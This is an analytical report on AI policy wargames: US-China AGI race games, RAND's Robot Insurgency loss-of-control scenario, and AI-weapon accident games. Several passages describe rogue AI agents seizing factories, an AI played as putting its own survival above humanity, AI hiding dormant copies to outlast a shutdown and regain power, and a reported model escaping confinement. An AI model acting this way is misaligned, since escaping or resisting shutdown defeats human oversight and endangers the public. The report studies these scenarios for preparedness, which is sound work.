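Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues that traditional arms control suits AI badly because compliance is hard to verify. Nuclear weapons require visible facilities that serve few other purposes, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to enforce standards that make military systems distinguishable,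 for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This would help governments see what their rivals' armed forces were using, but it would do less about a company training a dangerous civilian model.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which draws partly on tabletop exercises, proposes something much more ambitious. In its scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would remove much of the reason to race, but governments would have to agree on far more than the players of Two Moonshots could during a crisis.

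Supporters of an understanding with China should reconsider if China hid facilities or broke a smaller agreement. They should also reconsider if developers showed convincingly that they could control AGI, because the shared danger would then be smaller. Intelligence agencies might learn within days whether Chinese data centres were expanding, but the President would probably have to decide before anyone knew whether AGI could be controlled.

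Predd and Chessen, two of the researchers behind Two Moonshots, have since looked for a position both camps could accept. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a global security arrangement that keeps relations among competitors stable enough for other work on AI to continue. This is a sensible approach, since people who want to win the race also want to avoid a nuclear war. The two governments would still have to decide how fast to pursue AGI.

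### The race as a mathematical model

RAND researchers have also used game theory to model the dispute. In their model, each country weighs the benefits it expects from being first against the risks of accelerating, which include uncontrolled AI, new weapons in the hands of non-experts, and war between great powers. RAND acknowledges that the model leaves out much of the real race, but says it suggests incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

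In its newsletter, RAND compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A simpler model than RAND's shows how this could happen and where the players disagreed. Suppose that a country gains *g* if it accelerates alone, and that the country left behind loses *l*. Each accelerating programme also does expected harm *r* to each country, because an AI disaster would spread across borders. The table gives the results for the United States, and China's mirror them.

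| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0 | −*l* − *r* |
| **US accelerates** | *g* − *r* | −2*r* |

If China holds back, the United States does better by accelerating whenever *g* is larger than *r*. If China accelerates, the United States does better by accelerating whenever *l* is larger than *r*. When both conditions hold, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. With *g* and *l* at 10 and *r* at 3, both accelerate and end up at −6, although they could have had 0 by holding back together. An agreement to hold back would help both, but it would need inspections and penalties because each would still be tempted to cheat.

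If the danger is greater, so that *r* is larger than both *g* and *l*, each country should hold back even if the other doesn't, because its own programme would hurt it more than falling behind would. When *r* is larger than *g* but smaller than *l*, a country should hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. If both hold back, neither gains by cheating, but each needs to know that the other isn't racing, so reliable information about the rival's programme is especially valuable.

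Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In this simple model, that is true only if the risk outweighs the value of being first. Game theory therefore can't settle the argument between the two groups of players, because they disagree about how large each of these is. The model also assumes that the two countries are alike, but panellists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting warned against treating the competition as a symmetric race. If Chan is right about China's aims, Beijing may value being first less than Washington does.

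### What the companies would get

When players discussed what was slowing American AI companies down, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

These ideas were already circulating in Washington. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). It also wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. SCSP preferred several parallel government programmes. It argued that the country could afford to try more than one approach because AGI depends less on hardware than supercomputers or the space race did. The Foundation for American Innovation sees energy as a bottleneck because data centres need a lot of power and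 the industries that supply it are heavily regulated.

Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops Report 2025* (2025), an account of another gathering on AI, recommends using classified and unclassified data from agencies, national laboratories and universities through public-private partnerships, mainly to speed up scientific discovery. The players of Two Moonshots considered data as a way to help companies in a race. That raises a harder security problem, because a thief who stole a model trained on secret material might be able to extract some of it.

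Each kind of help makes sense only if it removes something that is holding the company back. A new power station would take years to build, so it wouldn't help in a 12-month race. Money is of little use to a company that can't buy more chips. A company that has already reached AGI may need power mainly to run many copies of its system rather than to build it. Officials would have to understand the company's position well enough to tell these cases apart.

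Support also gives the government something to bargain with. Players emphasised that the government and AI companies needed a framework for engagement that would allow more collaboration as the technology became more powerful. Such a framework could, for example, make public money conditional on better security and on access for government testers. The government could negotiate it much more easily before a company announced that it had AGI, because afterwards the company would know how badly the government wanted its cooperation.

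The more aggressive responses would also require the government to bypass its usual processes, which are slow partly because they let lawyers, budget officials, other agencies and Congress find mistakes. In Two Moonshots, the players who most wanted to skip these processes also relied most heavily on the uncertain judgment that being first would bring a lasting advantage. If they were wrong, the country might have provoked China and committed billions of dollars with few people in a position to object. One safeguard would be to make emergency support short-term and renewable, so that the usual checks could take place before it was renewed.

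Planning could reduce the conflict between speed and care. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that national security leaders should prepare for AI crises whether or not they expect AI to advance quickly. It notes that officials had foreseen many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends could take. A government that had already decided who could approve emergency support, and on what evidence, would have less need to improvise.

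### Concerns from business and civil society

RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario is about how advanced AI might affect the economy and society. Shenk, Girven, Smith and Sytsma combine its results with those of the Economic Crisis scenario in their report on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society.

Players worried most visibly about jobs. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and the four researchers conclude that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. The games also covered a period when the economy, trust in institutions and technical control over AI might all break down. In Two Moonshots, players mostly asked what would happen if China won the race. In the economic games, Americans could lose their jobs just as fast if the United States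 won.

The two sets of exercises also differ in who could act. In Two Moonshots, the President makes the decision and companies receive help. Cibralic and colleagues, drawing partly on RAND exercises, give companies and civil society a much larger role. They suggest that large AI developers and cloud providers set up separate teams for AI risk, with formal routes for passing warnings upwards. Smaller companies that use AI could start by naming a responsible executive, listing where they use it and making sure people can override it in important decisions. Employers, unions and community organisations could prepare for job losses by planning retraining and moving workers into other roles.

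Players in both sets feared that AI would move faster than government could, and officials who wanted a framework for working with AI companies were also admitting that they couldn't manage alone. Some of the differences between the sets come from the scenarios rather than the players' backgrounds, since people who hear about a Chinese crash programme will naturally talk about China, and people who hear about an economic collapse will talk about jobs. RAND could separate the two effects by giving Two Moonshots to business leaders and union officials, and an economic crisis to a group of only national security officials.

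## How did players respond to AI agents that nobody controlled?

Some players of Two Moonshots feared uncontrolled AI more than they feared China. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, uncontrolled AI causes the crisis, but the players don't know that when they start.

### The scenario and the four groups

The first turn opens with the deadly attack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots and utilities. RAND calls these targets cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment controlled by software. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They don't communicate with the players, and nobody knows their goals.

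RAND researchers had already used the phrase "robot insurgency" in their earlier work. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) looked at how to prepare as robots and advanced AI converge. An April 2025 version, quoted by the website The Sociable, warned that robots might be "one software update or hack away" from such an insurgency. In that warning, human adversaries with AGI direct the robots, but the second turn of the exercise has no known human adversary, so the players have nobody to threaten or bargain with.

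The four groups ranged from mostly junior analysts to only current or former officials, so a concern raised in all four is unlikely to reflect the interests of just one kind of player. However, every group heard nearly the same script, which may have prompted some of the shared concerns. The table sorts the main points by how many runs players raised them in, according to Smith and colleagues.

| Runs | What players asked about or wanted |
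|---|---|
| All four | The attacker's identity; whether more attacks were coming; a way to shut down infected machines; a way to attack the AI agents; backups for essential systems; cooperation with other countries, including China; AI for cyber defence |
| Two | The public's reaction; the security and civil rights problems of shutdown switches |
| One | Communications that the AI agents could not compromise |
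| No count given | Rapid analysis of AI models; the agents' motives; the side effects of emergency measures; ways to deter other states; rules of engagement |

A point with a low count may still be important. The civil rights problems, for example, came up during backcasting, which not every session includes.

### Attribution as a decision problem

Every group discussed who the most likely attacker was. The players needed to know because the best response to one suspect could be a serious mistake if another was responsible.

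| Suspect | Response players thought it called for | China's part in that response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| AI agent | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

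A government could start responding to terrorists and to an AI agent at the same time, though the two responses differ in speed and method. Neither response is compatible with the response to China. Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise quickly against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while also asking it to work closely with the United States against a rogue AI. Beijing would have little reason to share information about its networks with a country that was preparing to fight it. The President's main choice is therefore whether to treat China as the attacker.

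The President's choice depends on the probability *p* that China ordered the attack and on the damage each mistake would do. Seeking China's help does damage *h* if China is the attacker, and mobilising against China does damage *m* if it is innocent. Mobilising is better only if *p* × *h* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *m*, or equivalently if *p* is larger than *m* / (*m* + *h*). If a needless confrontation with a nuclear power would be three times as bad as misplaced trust, the President should be more than 75 per cent sure that China ordered the attack before mobilising.

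The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that if they were unsure, they would favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A more aggressive response makes sense if China is the likely source of the next attack, because trusting China would then do more harm. If *h* rises until it equals *m*, the President needs to be only just over 50 per cent sure that China is responsible. But if an AI agent is the likely source, *m* rises too, because the United States would be making an enemy of a country whose help it urgently needed. Fear of a second attack is therefore a good reason to disconnect vulnerable machines quickly, but a much weaker reason to mobilise against a suspect.

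Learning that an AI agent carried out the attack would not fully solve the problem either, because players also wanted to find the agent's origin or owner and to know whether the attack was deliberate. A Chinese military agent that had escaped its operators would fit two rows of the table. Cooperation might still be the best response, since Beijing would also have lost control, but American officials would first have to be convinced that the attack was an accident. The software might contain clues about who built it. Evidence of intent would more likely come from intelligence on the people involved, or from what they chose to disclose.

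Reports of similar attacks around the world make it somewhat less likely that a single government ordered them. But this is weak evidence, because an attacker might hit other countries as cover or lose control of its own weapon.

### Steps that make sense whoever is responsible

Players looked for no-regret actions, steps worth taking whatever had caused the crisis. They suggested strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including the systems commanders use to communicate and give orders. They also suggested isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

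These steps would also give investigators more time, because a country with better defences loses less if it wrongly trusts the attacker. If the steps halved *h* in the earlier example, the President would need to be about 86 per cent sure before mobilising, up from 75. This is a strong reason to pay for them in advance, even for someone who thinks a rogue AI is unlikely.

Isolating data centres is the hardest of these steps to justify without knowing the cause. It could stop an AI agent running in them, but it would do little against an attacker working from abroad on other machines. It would also cut off everyone who depended on those data centres, possibly including hospitals and banks. Whether officials regretted it would depend on how well they chose which data centres to isolate.

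### Shutting down the right machines

All four groups wanted to disconnect machines that the attack might have infected, but doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They wanted to switch off the riskiest systems and leave the rest running. To do that, officials would need to know which cyber-physical systems were in use across the country and be able to quickly reach the companies that make and operate them. Some of those companies could be abroad, because many of the robots could be imports.

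The players also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. They didn't have one, so they started with the critical infrastructure sectors defined by the Department of Homeland Security. These sectors are far too broad. An official who knows that water supplies are at risk still has to find out which utilities use the affected software and whether their staff can run the pumps by hand without it.

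The players' interest in a shutdown is weaker evidence than their doubts about whether it would work, because the script gave them the idea. In Smith and colleagues' summary of the first turn, the government is already considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. The script also included a hint about who the attacker might be. But players asked which machines to switch off, who would do it and how, and groups with very different backgrounds could not answer, which suggests a real gap.

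Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be physically part of each machine, because an attacker who controlled the software could block a command to stop. A switch that someone has to press by hand is much harder to abuse from a distance, but it is far too slow for stopping vehicles that are moving around a city. Officials could stop thousands of vehicles within minutes with a remote switch, but so could anyone who broke into the system.

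A government able to stop every car in an emergency could also violate civil rights by stopping the cars of people driving to a protest. One way to limit this risk would be to leave the switches with the machines' operators and require officials to justify each order to a court soon afterwards. That would add a step in an emergency, and it would work only if the operators were trustworthy and reachable.

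Players knew that their emergency measures would have serious social and economic effects, but they couldn't estimate them and asked for more analysis. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time if they know the country can survive it, and therefore gives priority to food supplies, medicines and backup power. These would also be useful in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so the case for them doesn't depend on how likely an AI crisis is.

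### What players still lacked once they knew the cause

In the second turn, the players got the attribution they had wanted, and all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the AI agents. If they had known the cause a week earlier, they would probably have wanted to cooperate then, but they would still have lacked most of the means to do so.

The players had no established channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. They wanted to set one up before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat. Otherwise, the first American message about a rogue AI might arrive just after the United States had been considering military action against China, and Chinese officials could easily take the message for a trick.

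One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which would make ordinary phone calls and emails unreliable. This also affects the other groups' plans, because all four groups recommended responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. An agent that could read or alter messages between them could learn the plan or send false orders.

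Players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI model quickly, to judge the threat and find ways to counter it. Some suggested building this expertise inside government, while others preferred to partner with AI companies, which employ most of the specialists. A partnership would be cheaper and faster to set up, but the company that best understood a rogue model might be the one that had built it, and it would have reasons to play down its responsibility. The government would therefore need at least a few experts of its own to check what the company told it. The owners of affected networks would also have to share information, since the government could not see much of the agents' behaviour by itself.

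The agents did not communicate, so the players had to guess at their goals. The players wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology so they could communicate with them. The exercise could not show whether communication would have helped, because the agents had no known motives in the scenario and the designers had not assigned anyone to play them.

Another gap was in the rules of engagement, which tell armed forces when and how they may use force. Existing rules assume human or state opponents, but an AI agent might be running on a server in an allied country, or on the same computers as a hospital's patient records. Commanders would need to know in advance whether they could attack it there, and with whose permission. Players also asked for ways to deter other governments from taking advantage while the United States was busy with the AI agents.

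### How far a counterattack should go

All four groups wanted to attack the AI agents in the second turn but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Smith and colleagues don't report that any group agreed on how far to go.

Vermeer, a member of the RAND team, later examined the extreme end of this range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to use against the rogue system. He chose options that one country could, in principle, use alone and at short notice. The pulse and the shutdown would also disrupt systems that people need to survive the crisis, including the communications and backups the players had asked for.

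The players' requests conflict in other ways. They wanted to capture copies of the AI for study, but a weapon that destroyed the infected computers could also destroy the copies. At least some players in every run argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted a playbook for continuing to develop it during the crisis. Developing AI requires data centres, so officials who disconnected too many could lose their best defence. A useful plan would have to specify which data centres to protect and keep running, and which to switch off.

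### What civilians should do

Two of the four groups discussed the public. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second, they considered whether people might take action against the machines. Some players thought the threat was serious enough to justify a form of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. Neither group reached agreement, but both wanted a plan for what to tell the public.

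The concern about panic may be misplaced. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that American debates about cybersecurity have long relied on a script in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public will panic. Lawson is criticising AI companies' disaster exercises, but the players in Robot Insurgency made a similar assumption about the public. Officials who expect panic may hold back information that people need, such as which vehicles or household robots are dangerous.

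Asking people to switch off their own devices and keep away from other machines would avoid much of the disagreement. People could switch their devices back on later, and neither step would destroy anything. These steps wouldn't be enough if machines were attacking people and ignoring their off switches, which is the situation supporters of civil defence had in mind.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation

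The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise started earlier in a crisis, when players had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control. Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang ran it alongside a symposium for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They introduced participants to the institute's research on AI risks, then gave them roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government.

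The players later saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, followed by indications that China might have discovered AGI. They had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how to contain the system, what response would be proportionate, and what the law and ethics allowed. Unlike players in Robot Insurgency, who can be sure that an attack has happened, they could have overreacted to a false alarm or mistaken a real loss of control for a foreign plot.

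The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that existing ways of managing crises may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. It doesn't say how many people played or what the teams decided, so readers can't tell which procedures failed or whether the players found good ones. It says the insights will inform research on loss of control and human oversight, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

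One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. RAND's players asked for a detailed response plan. The two views are compatible if the plan covers tasks rather than particular crises. Officials can decide in advance who may order a data centre to disconnect, even though nobody can list every way an AI might escape. Researchers have started writing such plans, including *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

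Members of the institute's working group had noticed that AI companies and researchers discussed loss of control in detail, while policymakers lacked a general awareness of it. The institute ran two tabletop exercises to test this impression and concluded that there was a "very real knowledge and perception gap" (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). That may well be true, but the paper gives no measurements or comparison between policymakers and technical experts, so the conclusion is best understood as the organisers' impression of the people who took part.

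### Exercises in which someone plays the AI

Other published accounts come from participants in exercises based on *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen players. One played the US President, another represented everyone who works on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on. Dice rolls determined its values, producing an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

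Having a person play the AI makes this exercise closer to a wargame than RAND's is, because the AI can react to what the humans do. But Adler admits that his plans as the AI were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be, so a human victory would not be very reassuring.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, is a player's account of another such exercise in Washington. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI rebelled openly, which the player considered the clearest warning they could have hoped for. Governments then agreed to unplug all the servers, much as RAND's players wanted to do with infected machines. But securing everything took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably regain power.

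The players judged the outcome themselves, and people with other assumptions might have judged differently. The account is still useful because it shows a specific way a shutdown can fail. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone turns the machines back on. An AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and restart when restrictions end. In these terms, the players in Washington had a plan to contain the AI but no way to neutralise it. RAND's players asked for a way to shut machines down, but their list of capabilities doesn't include a way to confirm that a machine is safe to restart.

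The player in Washington also noted that the shutdown had removed every other AI that might have fought the rogue one. Keeping some of them running might have helped, but the player worried that this would hand power to systems that people might not be able to control either. RAND's players would face the same problem if they depended on AI for cyber defence. Whether defenders would need to take this risk depends largely on whether simple, specialised tools could find hidden copies of the rogue AI, or only a system about as capable as the rogue AI could.

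### Whether any response could have worked

Many of RAND's players said that if a rogue AI had spread as widely as the second turn described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. This is the most serious objection to the exercise, because if no response can succeed, the players' preferences are weak evidence of which responses are good.

Smith and colleagues chose the scenario partly because of the potential size of the harm and partly because they wanted to study large AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control together, since a rogue AI would at first act through computer networks. The second reason is more convincing because many of the gaps would matter even if no AI ever escaped. A government that can't identify the machines it needs to disconnect is also unprepared for a Chinese cyberattack. The size of the potential harm is a good reason to study loss of control, but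 it doesn't require a scenario in which the AI has already spread worldwide.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes situations in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, which helps sort the players' requests. A government needs plans for response and recovery in the first case, but they are useless in the second, where only earlier preparation could have helped. RAND's players didn't know which situation they were in. If they could no longer regain control, a counterattack and new rules of engagement would have achieved little, but better-protected infrastructure built beforehand might have stopped the AI from getting that far.

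Gruetzemacher thinks preparation can turn an impossible situation into an extremely costly one. For example, autonomous machines might obey only commands that their hardware could verify, and people might keep physical control over rapid shutdowns of power systems. Such measures rely on limits that no AI could get around, however intelligent. But *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a demanding task. An attacker may need only one overlooked weakness, and much of the equipment in a modern economy is old or belongs to companies that can't afford to replace it. The Canadian workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe put prevention first, suggesting international cooperation to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence.

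The sudden discovery of the danger in Robot Insurgency may also be unrealistic. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the interviewer says that loss of control would probably not happen overnight with a dramatic blackout, and Tkeshelashvili describes a gradual erosion of human oversight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, but people can still correct the system. Level 5 is a fundamental failure of control, with large-scale harm and few ways to contain it. The second turn of Robot Insurgency is at or near level 5.

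The institute's view suggests that officials may have to make important decisions much earlier than in RAND's scenario, though a gradual loss of control could still end in a sudden crisis. In a level 3 scenario, the President would have to decide whether to restrict a product that millions of people found useful and that had not killed anyone. Attribution might be easier because the company would still be operating the system, but persuading people to accept the drawbacks of restricting it could be much harder. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of its confinement and reached another company. That incident has made this kind of exercise more relevant.

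Rerunning Robot Insurgency with rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure, as RAND plans, would address only part of the objection. The second turn shows that knowing who the attacker is doesn't give players a way to stop it. With a fixed script, designers must also decide in advance how much the added protection limits the damage, so a good result would partly reflect their assumptions.

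RAND could test the objection more directly by varying how far the agents have spread when players learn the truth. The agents might be in ten data centres for one group, a thousand for another, and worldwide for a third. If players could agree on a workable shutdown only in the first case, early detection would deserve more money than new weapons. If they failed even with ten data centres, the more urgent problem would be that nobody had the authority or practical means to switch the agents off.

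## How do AI weapons and accidents affect simulated US–China crises?

In Robot Insurgency, players did not know who had attacked them. When an AI-enabled weapon on a warship fires by mistake, the other side knows whose ship fired but can't tell whether anyone gave the order. Researchers have used wargames to study AI-enabled weapons since at least 2020, mostly in simulated crises around Taiwan and Japan.

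### From a single shot to a crisis

In an AI-enabled weapon, software helps choose targets or controls when the weapon fires. A human "in the loop" must approve each shot, a human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" has no part in the decision. Armed forces are most tempted to give up human approval in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to react.

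Suppose such a weapon on a US destroyer mistakes a Chinese fishing boat for an attacker. It can fire before the captain has looked at the screen, and long before the President's advisers could meet. Warships normally fire on orders, so Chinese leaders have reason to think Washington chose to attack. Washington says the weapon malfunctioned, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. China then prepares for more fighting, and American leaders, who know they ordered nothing, may mistake this for aggression.

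If both sides use AI weapons, the machines could also react to each other. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs responding to one another took nearly 9 per cent off the Dow Jones within minutes. Keating (2026) describes the fear of a similar "flash war" in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Unlike the crash, from which the stock market recovered in less than an hour, a missile strike cannot be reversed.

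AI can also cause a crisis without controlling a weapon. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and US forces prepared to intercept it. They called off the operation when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. People made every decision and caught the error in time, but requiring a person to approve each use of force gives little protection if that person has been misinformed.

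### RAND's game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports on a RAND wargame about deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely consequences too severe. China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems and used these settings to signal resolve.

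Junichi Fukuda recounts the game move by move in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020), a Japanese research organisation. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting military decisions. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. China then simply watched as the United States and Japan, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

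Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a large missile attack on the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The US side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

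Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Fukuda instead points mainly to the Americans' failure to understand the AI's blockade and to how easily players attacked uncrewed targets. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because slower weapons would not have helped the Americans understand why China was blockading a single port.

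The uncrewed targets seem to have encouraged risk-taking in the game, although they could have made the crisis safer, because a government has less reason to avenge a drone than a crew. China may have thought it could destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft without much danger, but the United States and Japan found the attacks unacceptable and responded by killing people. Neither side had told the other which losses it would tolerate.

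RAND's analysts thought escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was roughly how the United States and Japan operated. China left many decisions to AI while people crewed its submarine. The allies' approach was safer but put them at a military disadvantage because it left them reacting to China's moves.

This all comes from a single game, and other players might have ignored the blockade or stopped after losing a few drones. The Chinese AI's behaviour also depended on what people in 2020 imagined such a system would do, since neither country had then deployed autonomous forces on a large scale. The game is good evidence that a crisis can escalate this way, but it can't show how likely that is.

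### The Stanford experiment

A Stanford-led team designed a game that many groups could play, with a few details varied at random. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) first reported results from 107 national security experts in 21 teams, and a later version covers 214 players in 48 teams. The players acted as deputy cabinet officials advising the US President, in roles such as Deputy Secretary of Defense and commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific.

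The scenario takes place in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles and other weapons, which analysts warn could require up to 1,000 American military advisers and trainers on the island. China has responded with exercises that appear to simulate an invasion. A US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait is surrounded by China's maritime militia, which is made up of fishing boats and other civilian craft that work with its armed forces. The militia makes dangerous manoeuvres around a damaged US destroyer and fires light weapons at an American helicopter, but no one is hurt. The ships' crews are overworked and can't keep track of all the threats.

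The commander asks to use a new AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group, tells friend from foe and chooses which targets to fire on first. It can work by itself or leave the final decision to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The President wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

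In the first move, teams choose rules of engagement. They can let the AI select targets and fire, let it select targets while a person decides whether to fire, or leave both decisions to people. They can also order the ships to hold fire. Three days and hundreds of incidents later, a destroyer connected to the system opens fire on militia vessels and kills many Chinese fishermen. Teams then choose a response, which can include diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and military action.

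The table shows what the designers varied and how it affected the first 21 teams.

| What varied | One version | Other version | Effect on the teams' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the AI assessed threats correctly in tests | 70–85% | 95–99% | A possible effect, too uncertain to confirm |
| Crew training | Basic, with practice on the system for only part of the crew | Extensive, including tests under stress | None found |
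| China's behaviour after the shooting | Claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan | Condemns the United States but calls for calm, and its vessels leave the carrier group alone | Clear effect |

With only about ten teams in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of accuracy or training. Players would have had good reason to care about accuracy, because even a highly accurate system could make mistakes over three days in crowded waters. If the system had judged 200 encounters independently, it would have made about ten mistakes at 95 per cent accuracy and two at 99 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, it would have had about an 87 per cent chance of making at least one, though not every mistake would have led to a shot.

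Teams that acted aggressively in the first move had a 94 per cent probability of doing so again in the second, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had taken de-escalatory actions. These figures are better evidence that teams behaved consistently than that they wanted a war, because Lamparth and colleagues classed most of the options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and using military forces to preserve the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory, and the researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective. Language models also played the game and chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as people did.

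Every team faced the shooting, whatever rules it had recommended, so the experiment can't show whether human approval would have prevented the accident. It gives better evidence about the aftermath, because the designers assigned China's behaviour at random. Players responded differently when China called for calm and withdrew its vessels, which suggests that a government's conduct in the days after an accident can influence what its opponent does next.

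### The same accident from China's side

In the most fully reported recent game, political staffers and China specialists from both US parties played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and in that role advised President Xi Jinping. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran the game in Washington in autumn 2025, and Keating took part.

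In this version, the AI system belongs to China. A Chinese naval commander asks to switch on a hub that coordinates all his ships' defences and can respond to an attack faster than any person. It has reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but has never been used in combat. After a tense discussion, Keating's group recommended using it only if the leadership gave the final order to fire.

A few days later the system malfunctioned, fired on a US vessel and killed American service members. US politicians and journalists called for retaliation, and US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and stationing troops there. The players were close to war even though they had chosen the cautious setting.

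All the groups in the game kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis worsened. Keating doesn't say how many groups there were, and he agreed not to name or quote the other players. The players were Americans imagining how Chinese leaders would think, so their caution is weak evidence of what the Central Military Commission would do.

Keating's account doesn't explain how a weapon that needed a human order could fire by mistake. If the software malfunctioned and overrode its setting, the navy needs better testing and a physical barrier that stops the weapon from firing without approval. If someone approved a bad recommendation, the navy needs to train its officers better and give them more time to decide. A future version of the game could give some groups one explanation and some the other, to see whether they would switch the system back on.

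The two games are not independent. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, also worked on *Human vs. Machine*, and a player briefing from the Hoover Institution (2023) already contained the 2026 crisis over Taiwan. Agreement between the games could therefore come partly from their shared scenario.

Both later games support RAND's broader point that an AI system can take a crisis in a direction its owners did not want. But the groups in the 2025 game never chose full autonomy, while RAND's players had used it to show resolve. This may be because officials have become more wary of AI, or because RAND's players set their missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, when they were not under attack.

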